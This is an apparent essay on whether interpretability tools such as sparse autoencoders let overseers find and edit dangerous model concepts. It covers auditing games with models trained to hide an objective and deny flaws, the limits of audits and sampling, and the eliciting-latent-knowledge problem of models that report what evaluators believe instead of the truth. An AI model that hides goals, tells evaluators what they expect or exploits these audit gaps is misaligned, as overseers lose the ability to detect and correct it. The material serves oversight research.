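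A linear probe, a simple classifier, was nearly perfect on both sets when given the full activation. A probe restricted to a single SAE feature could not fit even its training data. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts like those it had trained on but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat transcripts closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's whole reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new prompts, so the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent.

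They do not know whether the SAE missed a concept that the model has or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Either way, an overseer reading the list would not have found one feature that captured harmful intent.

A listed feature can also have arbitrary exceptions because of feature absorption, as when a mathematics feature stays off for algebra. This results from the training penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the total length of the features' contributions. Suppose "mathematics" and "algebra" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and a text about algebra contains one unit of each. Using both features gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points along their sum rebuilds the same activation with a contribution of length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours an algebra feature that contains some mathematics,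 and leaves the mathematics feature to cover mathematics except algebra.

A feature labelled "deception" could fail to activate on deceptive financial reports if a feature labelled "quarterly results" had absorbed that case. The overseer would ablate the first feature and see no reason to ablate the second. Smith and colleagues give absorption as one reason to doubt that current SAEs capture a model's true concepts, though they note that a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, has substantially reduced it.

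Training an SAE starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. An overseer who finds nothing dangerous in one dictionary has checked the result of only one run. Comparing several dictionaries would help if each missed different features, but they may all miss the rare ones, as most of the SAEs did in Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial activations. Smith and colleagues are also unsure whether a real model has a single true set of concepts, and without one, "every feature" has no fixed meaning.

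### What a certificate can guarantee

It is possible to put a limit on some of these losses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, leave out the error term, and run the rest of the model as usual. They first collect a pool $G$ of all the features that are among the strongest on any text in a calibration set. Then they prove that

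$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's average loss on new text, and $R(h_G)$ is its average loss when it has to work from features in the pool. The term $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss from the reconstruction, $\eta$ is the share of new texts that need a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate the three terms on the right from fresh text and add a margin for sampling error.

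They count a certificate as informative if its bound is below the loss of a predictor that gives every token the same probability. They got informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Later layers of the Llama model were much easier to certify than earlier ones, but the choice of layer mattered little in GPT-2 Small.

This is a low bar, because guessing evenly among 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, takes 17 bits per token, while a trained model takes only a few. An SAE could lose much of what the model has learned and still pass. As Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge, measuring the model's loss directly would give a tighter bound on that loss. The reason to use the SAE is to learn whether its features preserve the model's predictions.

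The certificate does not cover what the features mean, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal put outside the scope of their work. An SAE with a wrong label on every feature would get the same certificate. The certificate also concerns average loss, and a behaviour that appears in one text in a million can change that average by at most a millionth of $\Delta$, however harmful the behaviour is.

The sampling margin is far larger than that. For $\eta$ it is

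$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. With 10,000 texts and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.014. So even if no text in the test needed a feature outside the pool, the certificate would allow for 1.4% of new texts to need one. And the new texts must come from the same source as the test texts, so a situation that the test never included is not covered.

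Reconstructing a model's activations more accurately may not help with the tasks overseers care about. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to the usefulness of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and reports that probes built on SAE features did not consistently beat simpler probes in difficult conditions.

### How much a sample can rule out

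Few overseers will read a million labels. Suppose one picks 300 features at random, examines each carefully, and finds nothing dangerous. If a share $p$ of the dictionary is dangerous, the chance of missing every dangerous feature is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

At 95% confidence, then, up to 1% of the features could still be dangerous, which is 10,000 in a dictionary of a million. Larger samples lower the limit, but slowly:

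| Features inspected, none found dangerous | Dangerous features still possible in a million |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 98 |
| 300,000 | 8 |
| 950,000 | 0 |

At one minute per feature, the last row would take one person about eight working years.

The table assumes that the overseer always recognises a dangerous feature. If the chance of recognising one is $s$, the limit for a small sample of $n$ features becomes roughly $3/(ns)$. An overseer who recognises half of the dangerous features, and finds none in a sample of 300, can rule out only shares above 2%, or 20,000 dangerous features in a million. When a model contains a danger that people do not understand, $s$ approaches zero, and the overseer cannot rule out any share by inspecting more features.

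A rare dangerous feature is even harder to catch. It may be missing from the dictionary, so no sample of the dictionary can include it. If it is there, it may have no usable label. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues use for labelling, a feature that fires on one token in a million would fire about ten times. One that fires on a token in 100 million has about a 10% chance of firing even once. Such rare features are not unusual. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models have information about several members of their own team, whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens.

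The overseer could do better by searching for labels that sound dangerous, or by writing text meant to activate a suspected feature, but both methods require the overseer to already have a possible problem in mind.

### Deleting everything that nobody has approved

Whitelisting features would not require the overseer to name a danger in advance. The overseer keeps only the features they have approved and deletes the rest, including any that are harmful in ways nobody has thought of. Sam Marks, first author of the SHIFT experiment, distinguishes this from blacklisting features, which is what SHIFT did.

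Marks had simple classifiers in mind. Using a whitelist on a whole language model would probably make it much less capable. The overseer would have to delete every feature they did not understand, along with the error term, which nobody has approved but the model depends on. In a model more capable than its overseers, some of those features may be what makes it more capable. The remaining features could still have wrong labels or do harm in combination. A whitelist makes more sense for a narrow task that needs only a few features.

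### Are unknown unknowns still worth looking for?

Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority because of their results. Other groups had reported disappointing results on probing, unlearning and steering, and SAEs had succeeded mostly on niche or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained failures. Researchers disagreed about what the decision meant for problems nobody has thought of.

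Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, separated three hopes for SAEs: that they would find unknown unknowns, represent them crisply, and break a model down completely. Nanda thought the team had tested the last two, and that finding unknown unknowns "remains promising", though it is a weaker claim on its own. Most of the good applications Nanda knew of involved discovery or generating hypotheses. The interpretability researcher Tom McGrath gave a more general reason why SAEs might help with discovery. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs examples of the concept it should detect, so someone must already have thought of that concept.

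Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found that some of the SAE features useful for detecting harmful requests responded to quirks of formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. This showed them a flaw in their data that they had not planned to look for. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results for finding false cues and poor data. Smith and colleagues accept that they could plausibly have found the flaw another way, given more time.

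Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. Marks attributes most of the rest to cases where overseers know what worries them but have no data that separates it from what they want, as with gender in the SHIFT experiment. Marks also doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability is worth much more than a vague, approximate kind. If interpretability will ever be useful, the approximate kind should already be useful.

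Marks did not accept the probing experiment as a test of completeness, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe. Nanda replied that the probing result was only one factor, alongside absorption, missing features and the failure of several other applications. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for enumerative safety had good reason to lower their expectations.

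Another commenter questioned whether Marks's favoured problem would come up in practice, because interpretability takes a lot of work and the same effort might produce the missing data. Nobody has measured how often that is true, and the 35% is also a personal judgement.

The disagreement matters less for edits than it might seem. Marks's cases suit an edit because the overseer already has a target. In Nanda's cases, someone might notice a problem through a feature, and could make an edit once they understood the problem. Neither set of cases relies on a complete list. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how the DeepMind team has since stopped pursuing complete understanding in favour of measurable tasks tied to specific safety goals.

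### Auditing games

An experiment can test whether interpretability helps people discover problems. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. The auditors do not know what the flaw is, so for them it is close to an unknown unknown.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was to do whatever the model believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

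People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* therefore gave it to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Because it tended to fixate on its first ideas, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. That gain is modest, since four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time. Perhaps the agents made the same mistakes, or the correct answer was hard to pick out from the wrong ones.

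Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, were both important to the agent's success. Marks, who worked on the original game, took how well semantic search worked as a sign that interpretability was less necessary for this task than it had seemed.

A success rate also shows how much a clean result is worth. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and the audit raises no false alarms. If the audit would find such a flaw 42% of the time and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only from 20% to about 13%:

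$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.58}{0.2 \times 0.58 + 0.8} \approx 0.13$$

With a single agent's success rate of 13%, it falls to about 18%. Even these figures assume that the audit is as good at finding natural flaws as planted ones.

### Does a planted flaw stand in for a natural one?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a specific reason to doubt it. The researchers studied 33 models with planted properties, made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice in areas such as medicine and finance, six kept a word secret, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

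Their method requires no SAE and no labels:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. Subtract one model's activations from the other's at the middle layer, and average the difference at each of the first five tokens.
3. Translate the average difference into the tokens it most resembles.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with the difference and read what it writes.

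The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the difference often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. The tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the model trained to express a love of cats, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice.

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which formed hypotheses and tested them by questioning both models. The agent had never seen the training data and had no hints about the subject. Compared with agents that could only question the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and more than 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

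The discovery is impressive, but the researchers warn that the traces may be a form of overfitting. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the model may have learned a slight, constant bias toward it. When they ablated the difference, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. When they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the traces mostly disappeared, although in some cases the model learned the planted property less well.

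A natural flaw would more likely develop during broad training on many kinds of data, so it might leave no such trace. There may also be no earlier version of the model without the flaw that is otherwise similar enough for a useful comparison. The difficulty also depends on how a flaw is planted. Auditing agents have an easier time with flaws planted through synthetic documents than with those planted through demonstrations of the bad behaviour.

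Planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones in some ways, because experimenters can train a model to deny its flaw, as they did in the game with the hidden objective. But someone had to think of every planted flaw and describe it well enough to train it into a model and grade the auditors' answers, so the games cannot include a flaw that people would fail to recognise when they saw it.

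Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, and has also used its agents on real models. One agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, had found seven of ten planted behaviours in tests. In Claude 4 it brought out several behaviours that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into blissful spiritual talk. The agent found this by reading the model's output, and people then had to read many transcripts to decide which findings mattered. Newer audits also use natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences and so do not depend on a fixed dictionary, but someone must still recognise a problem in the description before anyone can choose an edit.

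## Would a more capable model use concepts that people have words for?

An overseer can label a feature whose examples show attempts to mislead the user because people already have the concept of misleading someone. A model that knows things people don't may also use concepts that people lack. An explainer would then have to either describe some of its features in the nearest familiar words, giving labels that might be wrong in the cases that matter most, or conclude that the examples have nothing in common.

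### An early forecast

This worry is older than sparse autoencoders. The 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes what Olah expected to happen as models improved. He led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Another researcher wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah and warns that it is an interpretation of his views.

Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, and Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Olah expected more capable models to have room for the real concepts and so be easier to understand, up to roughly human level. Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image classifier that is more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. Beyond human level, Olah expected the concepts to remain crisp but become "quite alien".

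The post's author suspected that legibility would fall at that point only because the reader is human, so an overseer with enough help from AI might keep up. No data supported either prediction, because no model available in 2019 was near the disputed part of the curve.

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Knowing that something is a tree tells you a lot about its leaves, its roots and how it will look next year. Any system that has to predict the world with limited memory, whether a person or a neural network, would benefit from the same summary. Alignment researchers call this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is right, a more capable model will have more concepts than people do but still have most of theirs. The related platonic representation hypothesis is that different networks converge on similar representations as they improve, because they all model the same world.

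Language models are a poor test of either hypothesis. They learn from human text, so they could have picked up human concepts even if those concepts were not especially natural. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, still found human chess concepts in its activations. They took positions that people had sorted by strategic theme and looked for a direction along which positions with the theme scored higher than those without it. In one late layer, this ordering also held for 92% of the comparisons on new positions. When they strengthened such a direction, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on that theme, so the network apparently used the concept as well as representing it.

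Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects similar cases. Image models arrange colours by hue, saturation and lightness. A genome model, trained on DNA instead of human writing, arranges species to match the tree of life.

A model could share people's concepts in familiar areas and still use concepts elsewhere that people don't have. Two very capable models could also converge on a concept that no person has.

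A close match may not be enough, either. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, a critique of the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, doubts that language models' concepts match human ones precisely enough for the match to hold under optimisation. Suppose a model's concept of an honest answer agrees with ours on 999 of every 1,000 possible answers. The two concepts then differ on about 1,000 answers in a million. Training that rewards answers for being honest in the model's sense and for pleasing users may steer the model towards exactly those 1,000.

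Sometimes people have words for a model's concept but don't think to look for it. In a recorded session of the Bau Lab (2026), David Bau described a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers expected it to represent which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. Instead, it represented whether each piece was "mine" or "theirs" to the player about to move. An overseer who had read only examples from Black's turns might label the "mine" feature "black piece here". The label would fit every example, but on White's turns the feature marks white pieces, so an edit based on the label would change the wrong ones.

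### How researchers found new ideas in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another, who can then use it to solve a task, so a concept does not need a name.

The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were probably difficult. The two versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength.

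Before AlphaZero moves, it searches a tree of possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines that the search had rated lower. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that this concept was a direction in the network's activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activation after $t$ moves of a worse one. They looked for the vector $v$ that solves

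$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. The constraint requires the preferred line to contain more of the concept at every step. The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and minimising it favours vectors with few nonzero entries. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as it stands, so a working version also needs a margin or a fixed length.) Some plans work by preventing something, and for those the inequality runs the other way. The method would miss any concept that is not a single direction.

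This procedure produced many candidates, including concepts people already know and patterns that apply to only one position. Two filters removed most of them.

The first filter kept a concept only if AlphaZero could teach it to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. Training a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, but some of these may have been teachable, because it also removes concepts that the student already had.

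The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, then the same number from games between strong human players. In the layer they used, AlphaZero's games produced activations that spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The raw positions showed no such difference. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the $k$ main directions of each set. If $u_i^h$ are the directions from human games and $u_i^a$ those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

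$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2$$

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. The novelty test measures what appears in human games, not what players know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get to play could look new.

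### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters who were among the best players in the world. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage.

1. The player solved puzzles without help.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's move and the main lines it had calculated.
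3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below follow from the percentages and the number of puzzles at each stage.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 42 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 25 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 16 |
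| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 6 |

All four players improved, and together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But the third player gained only two puzzles and the fourth only one. The final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The scores could also understate what the players learned, because in the last stage they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

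In a puzzle for one of the concepts, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where Black could chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreated to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3, which is the natural move and saves a turn. But the pawn on h6 weakens the shelter around Black's king, and several moves later that weakness makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's plan was to advance pawns in front of its own king, which players learn to avoid. For this concept, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before the training and in two of four afterwards.

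The training did not teach a second concept, which involved playing for space while a pawn behind instead of winning the pawn back. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

### Learning without a label

None of the players received a name for what they were learning. They saw positions, moves and calculations, and worked out the rest.

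Schut and colleagues described the first concept as involving plans that improve the placement of one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, and that exploit weaknesses. They also measured its links to known concepts and found that the strongest were with space and with recapturing pieces. All this may be accurate, but it also describes much of ordinary good chess and would give a grandmaster no particular reason to move the bishop to g5. If an explainer gave a feature this label, many positions would fit the label without activating the feature.

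The experiment shows that someone can learn part of a concept from examples when the available description is too vague to be useful. An overseer might therefore do better to study a foreign feature's examples closely than to ask for a better phrase. However, the experiment did not compare teaching by example with teaching by description, since no player got only the description.

AlphaZero's new concepts were also fairly close to human ones. They mostly combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of play, and Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant in a given position. But the researchers selected concepts that a network could learn from a few examples, and tested them on people who had studied chess for most of their lives. The result therefore gives little evidence about concepts that a network can't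 learn that way, or about overseers who are not experts in the model's field.

### Checks from outside the model

Chess players can also find out whether an idea works by playing it, and parts of biology allow similar tests. Goodfire reports that researchers found a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease in an epigenomic model, which learns from chemical marks that affect how genes work. The biomarkers appeared as a clean curve in the model's activation space. No existing label described this pattern, but a biomarker by definition tracks a disease. Researchers can therefore test it on people whose diagnosis they already know, even before anyone understands why the model represents it as it does.

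The check can be even stricter in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) says that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. People could accept the result without understanding that construction, because OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. They only had to confirm that the statement Lean checked was the conjecture.

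A feature label has no such checker. To build one, someone would have to define "intends to deceive" as precisely as mathematicians define the conjecture, so that a program could decide whether a given activation meets the definition. And an unfamiliar concept that correlates with a disease is useful even if nobody can explain it, whereas an overseer who is choosing an edit has to know whether the concept is harmful. Playing strength, diagnoses and proofs do not answer that. (A concept can also have a perfectly good name and still be impossible to check, as with truth on questions that only the model can answer.)

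### Are large models more legible than researchers thought?

Several recent results suggest that foreign concepts may be less common than the early forecast implied. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped develop OpenAI's method for labelling neurons in 2023 and now works at Goodfire, an AI company. He thinks neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts usually began by detecting one concept and then spread to neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape that both have in common.

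Cammarata calls each neuron's positive and negative activations its two poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. The exact shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

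Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but in the new version, which had the same size and training data, 99 to 100% were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. In small versions, a single neuron might respond to all cars, while large versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. These results support the rising part of Olah's curve but are weak evidence about the far end, because an image classifier learns to sort pictures into categories that people chose and named.

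*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports measurements for another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote descriptions of its neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but that comparison is easy and can hide very low precision. In a more demanding test, the researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones the judge had guessed from the description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. So a short description in ordinary words captured most of what the rest of the network used from the neuron. The missing 27% may be fine detail or the part of the concept that has no ordinary words.

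Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people can explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

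A model's size causes a problem even if each neuron is legible. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on a token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 2 to 4% of those were not understood, as in Cammarata's audits of a different model, about 6,000 to 11,000 neurons that matter on a single token would have no explanation, and a few foreign concepts could easily be among them.

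Some neurons seem to match no human concept only because they have been badly labelled. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two subjects that seem unrelated, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John" in the output. Its automatic label, written from the text that activates it, does not mention John. When Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. An overseer should therefore look at a feature's effects before concluding that no word fits it.

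The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, points out that people wanted interpretability because models can behave in new ways in unexpected situations. A model may need few foreign concepts to predict ordinary web pages. Any it has are more likely to be active when it works on a problem that its overseers cannot solve. An audit of such problems could come out much worse than 2 to 4%, or it could show that even new results are built from familiar concepts, as they mostly were in chess.

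### Can a weaker model label a stronger one?

If the concepts are shared, the explainer can be less capable than the model it describes. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026), tsogt asserts that the platonic representation hypothesis is right and that weaker models can therefore interpret larger ones. The post compares the task to a party game in which players describe a secret word using a vocabulary of only 33 words, which is usually possible for "chocolate" or "salt". The comparison is limited because the guesser already knows what chocolate is. Describing something to a person who has never come across it takes much longer, and it is harder to tell whether they have understood.

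A smaller model can technically serve as the explainer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a way to insert a feature's direction into an explainer as if it were a word in the prompt. If the two models' activations differ in size, a learned linear map converts between them. But the explainer learns from descriptions that another language model wrote and scored. If those descriptions use the nearest familiar words for a concept that people have no word for, the explainer will learn to use those words too.

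A direct test would be to label the same model's features with weaker and weaker explainers and record when the labels stop predicting the effects of edits. The result would be most useful for features that are active when the model does something the explainer cannot do.

### New words for model concepts

Schut and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by their co-author Been Kim, say that teaching people what only a machine knows may require new language. They avoided the need for new language by relying on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from chess positions.

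Chess players made up the word "zugzwang" for a position in which a player would be fine if they could pass, but any move they make loses. For people who have seen such positions, the word replaces a long explanation and lets them notice and discuss new cases. It would be useless to someone who has never seen one.

A new word for a feature could work in the same way. The researcher would pick a word with no existing meaning and define it by examples, close cases where the feature stays off, and a record of what changes when someone ablates the feature. People would then study part of this collection and try to sort the rest, as the grandmasters did with new puzzles. If several people who trained separately sort the cases the same way, and their answers match the feature's activity, the word means something to them. If they cannot learn to sort the cases, the overseer knows that the feature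 is beyond this group of people, which is more useful than a familiar label that is subtly wrong. An invented word also avoids the misleading associations of a label like "flattery", which an overseer will assume they already understand.

Each grandmaster spent considerable time on every puzzle and still worked on only three or four concepts, so nobody could learn thousands of new words this way. An overseer would have to choose which features to name without meaningful labels to guide the choice. Even learning a word perfectly only lets people recognise the concept. The grandmasters could judge AlphaZero's ideas because they already knew what it means to win. To choose an edit, the overseer would also have to work out what the concept leads the model to do, and whether any of that is dangerous.

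## Can overseers tell a feature for truth from a feature for what people believe?

An overseer may be unable to recognise a model's feature for truth, even though people can judge whether a great many statements are true. A model trained on human text and human ratings is likely to represent both what is true and what people believe. These coincide on almost every statement that people can check, so those statements rarely help an overseer tell the two features apart. An overseer who ablates the truth feature by mistake may be left with a model that tells people what they already think.

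### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good. In the standard example, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks the same. The model may have to represent the tampering to predict the footage, but people watching the footage couldn't see it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the model to report facts like this.

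The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an addition to the model that reads its activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". People supply the correct answers in cases they understand. Two kinds of reporter would get perfect scores in this training: a direct translator, which reports what the model represents about the diamond, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. As *ELK Proposal* explains, the human simulator gets every training question right because it reproduces the process that produced the answers. The two reporters give different answers only in cases where people would be fooled, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases.

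ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one attempt to separate truth from what people believe. Suppose a diamond is safe in one case and stolen in another, but the camera footage is identical. A human simulator, which reports what a person would believe from the footage, must give the same answer in both cases. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers change with what is really happening. But a reporter could also earn that reward by responding to an irrelevant hidden detail, so the reward does not guarantee accurate answers.

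Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, made the problem precise. An answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if the model considers no other answer more probable:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

Here $\Pr_A$ stands for the model's own beliefs and $o$ for what it observes. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that its evaluator considers most likely.

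They proved that if a model can learn to predict the mistakes the evaluator makes in training, every model that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the evaluator marks 10,000 answers and is predictably wrong about 100 of the questions. An honest model that knows all the answers gets 9,900 marks, and the simulator gets 10,000. If the evaluator made no mistakes, both would get 10,000. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training then doesn't favor the truth over what the questioner thinks is true. Friedl and colleagues also proved that if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training data, training that doesn't favor one equally capable model over another may produce the simulator.

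The second result does not show that dishonesty is likely, because real training may favour one of the two, perhaps because it is easier to learn. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) suggests that in simple artificial worlds there is little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a way to push training towards honesty. The model learns to answer under several levels of oversight, and in deployment its developers ask for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly to that ideal evaluator, which nobody has.

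The impossibility result covers training that depends only on what a model does, so an overseer might still be able to find out which kind it is by looking inside the model.

### Two classifiers with the same answers

Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, turned this possibility into a test for interpretability. Let $D$ be all the inputs for some task, and $D_a$ the ambiguous part of it, on which a good classifier $C_g$ and a bad classifier $C_b$ always agree:

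$$C_g(x) = C_b(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D_a$$

The overseer has to work out which classifier is more accurate on the whole of $D$. They may study both classifiers' activations, but they never see the correct answer for any input on which the two disagree.

In the strict version, the overseer has task data only from $D_a$. In the relaxed version, they also have inputs from outside $D_a$, but not the answers. For ELK, $D_a$ consists of statements that well-informed people can reliably judge. $C_g$ gives the best guess of a model more capable than any person, and $C_b$ gives the best guess of a well-informed person.

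Marks thinks SHIFT solved a simple strict case when it removed gender from a classifier of professions. A commenter objected that the SAE and its labels came from general web text, which includes women who are professors and men who are nurses, so the experiment was closer to the relaxed version. Marks replied that the biased biographies alone would probably have been enough, since anyone could see that some features fired only on female pronouns. Those biographies could not have ruled out a feature for female pronouns that refer to nurses, but Marks thought that hypothesis too strange to worry about. The alternative hypothesis is more plausible with truth and belief, because one would expect to find a feature in $C_b$ that fires on statements people believe.

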